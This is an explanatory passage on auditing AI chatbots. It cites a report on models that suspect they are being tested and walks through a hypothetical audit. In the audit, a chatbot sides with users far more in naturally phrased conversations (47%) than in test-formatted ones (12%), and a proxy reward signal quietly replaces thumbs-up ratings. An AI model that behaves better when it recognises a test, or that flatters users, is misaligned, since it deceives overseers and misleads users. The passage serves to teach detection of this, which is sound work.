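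**The model behaves better in tests.** The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that one new model considered, in nearly every case, that it might be in an alignment test. This doesn't prove that a model would act differently outside a test, but it makes good results less reassuring. Volkswagen deliberately fitted diesel cars with software that recognised laboratory tests and cut emissions only during them. Researchers helped expose this by measuring exhaust on the road. Regulators can check a chatbot in a similar way by examining a random sample of real conversations, with users' identities removed. If flattery is much more common there than in comparable tests, the tests are missing it.

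### An audit that passes on paper

Suppose a company promises to stop training its advice chatbot on thumbs-up ratings because they encouraged it to take the user's side in quarrels. A year later, an auditor the company chose finds that it no longer uses the ratings in its reward signals, launch metrics or bonus formula. A new signal called "resonance" makes up 15% of the reward. The company says it measures whether the chatbot has understood the user.

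The company also tests each version on 600 quarrels in which a panel judged the user to be in the wrong. The old version sided with the user in 50% of them, and the new one in 12%. The auditor reports that the company has kept its promise.

A second inspector rewrites the same quarrels as ordinary conversations, in which the user tells the story over several messages, and sends them from normal accounts. The new version of the AI system takes the user's side in 282 of the 600 conversations, or 47%. The old version does so in 300, or 50%, on the same test. The difference of three percentage points could easily be due to chance.

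She then sends the company's original wording from the same accounts, and the new version's rate drops back to 12%. The facts of the quarrels haven't changed, so the chatbot must be responding to the format, either because it recognises a test or because the company trained it on similar examples.

Next she asks how the company calculates resonance. An engineer explains that a model predicts whether the user will thank the chatbot. In 37 of 40 A/B tests from before the promise, the same version would have won on resonance and on thumbs-up ratings.

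Every document the first auditor read was accurate, and the company had stopped using thumbs-up ratings. To find out how much resonance contributes, the inspector should have the company retrain the model without it. The inspector should then test both versions on quarrels the company has never seen.
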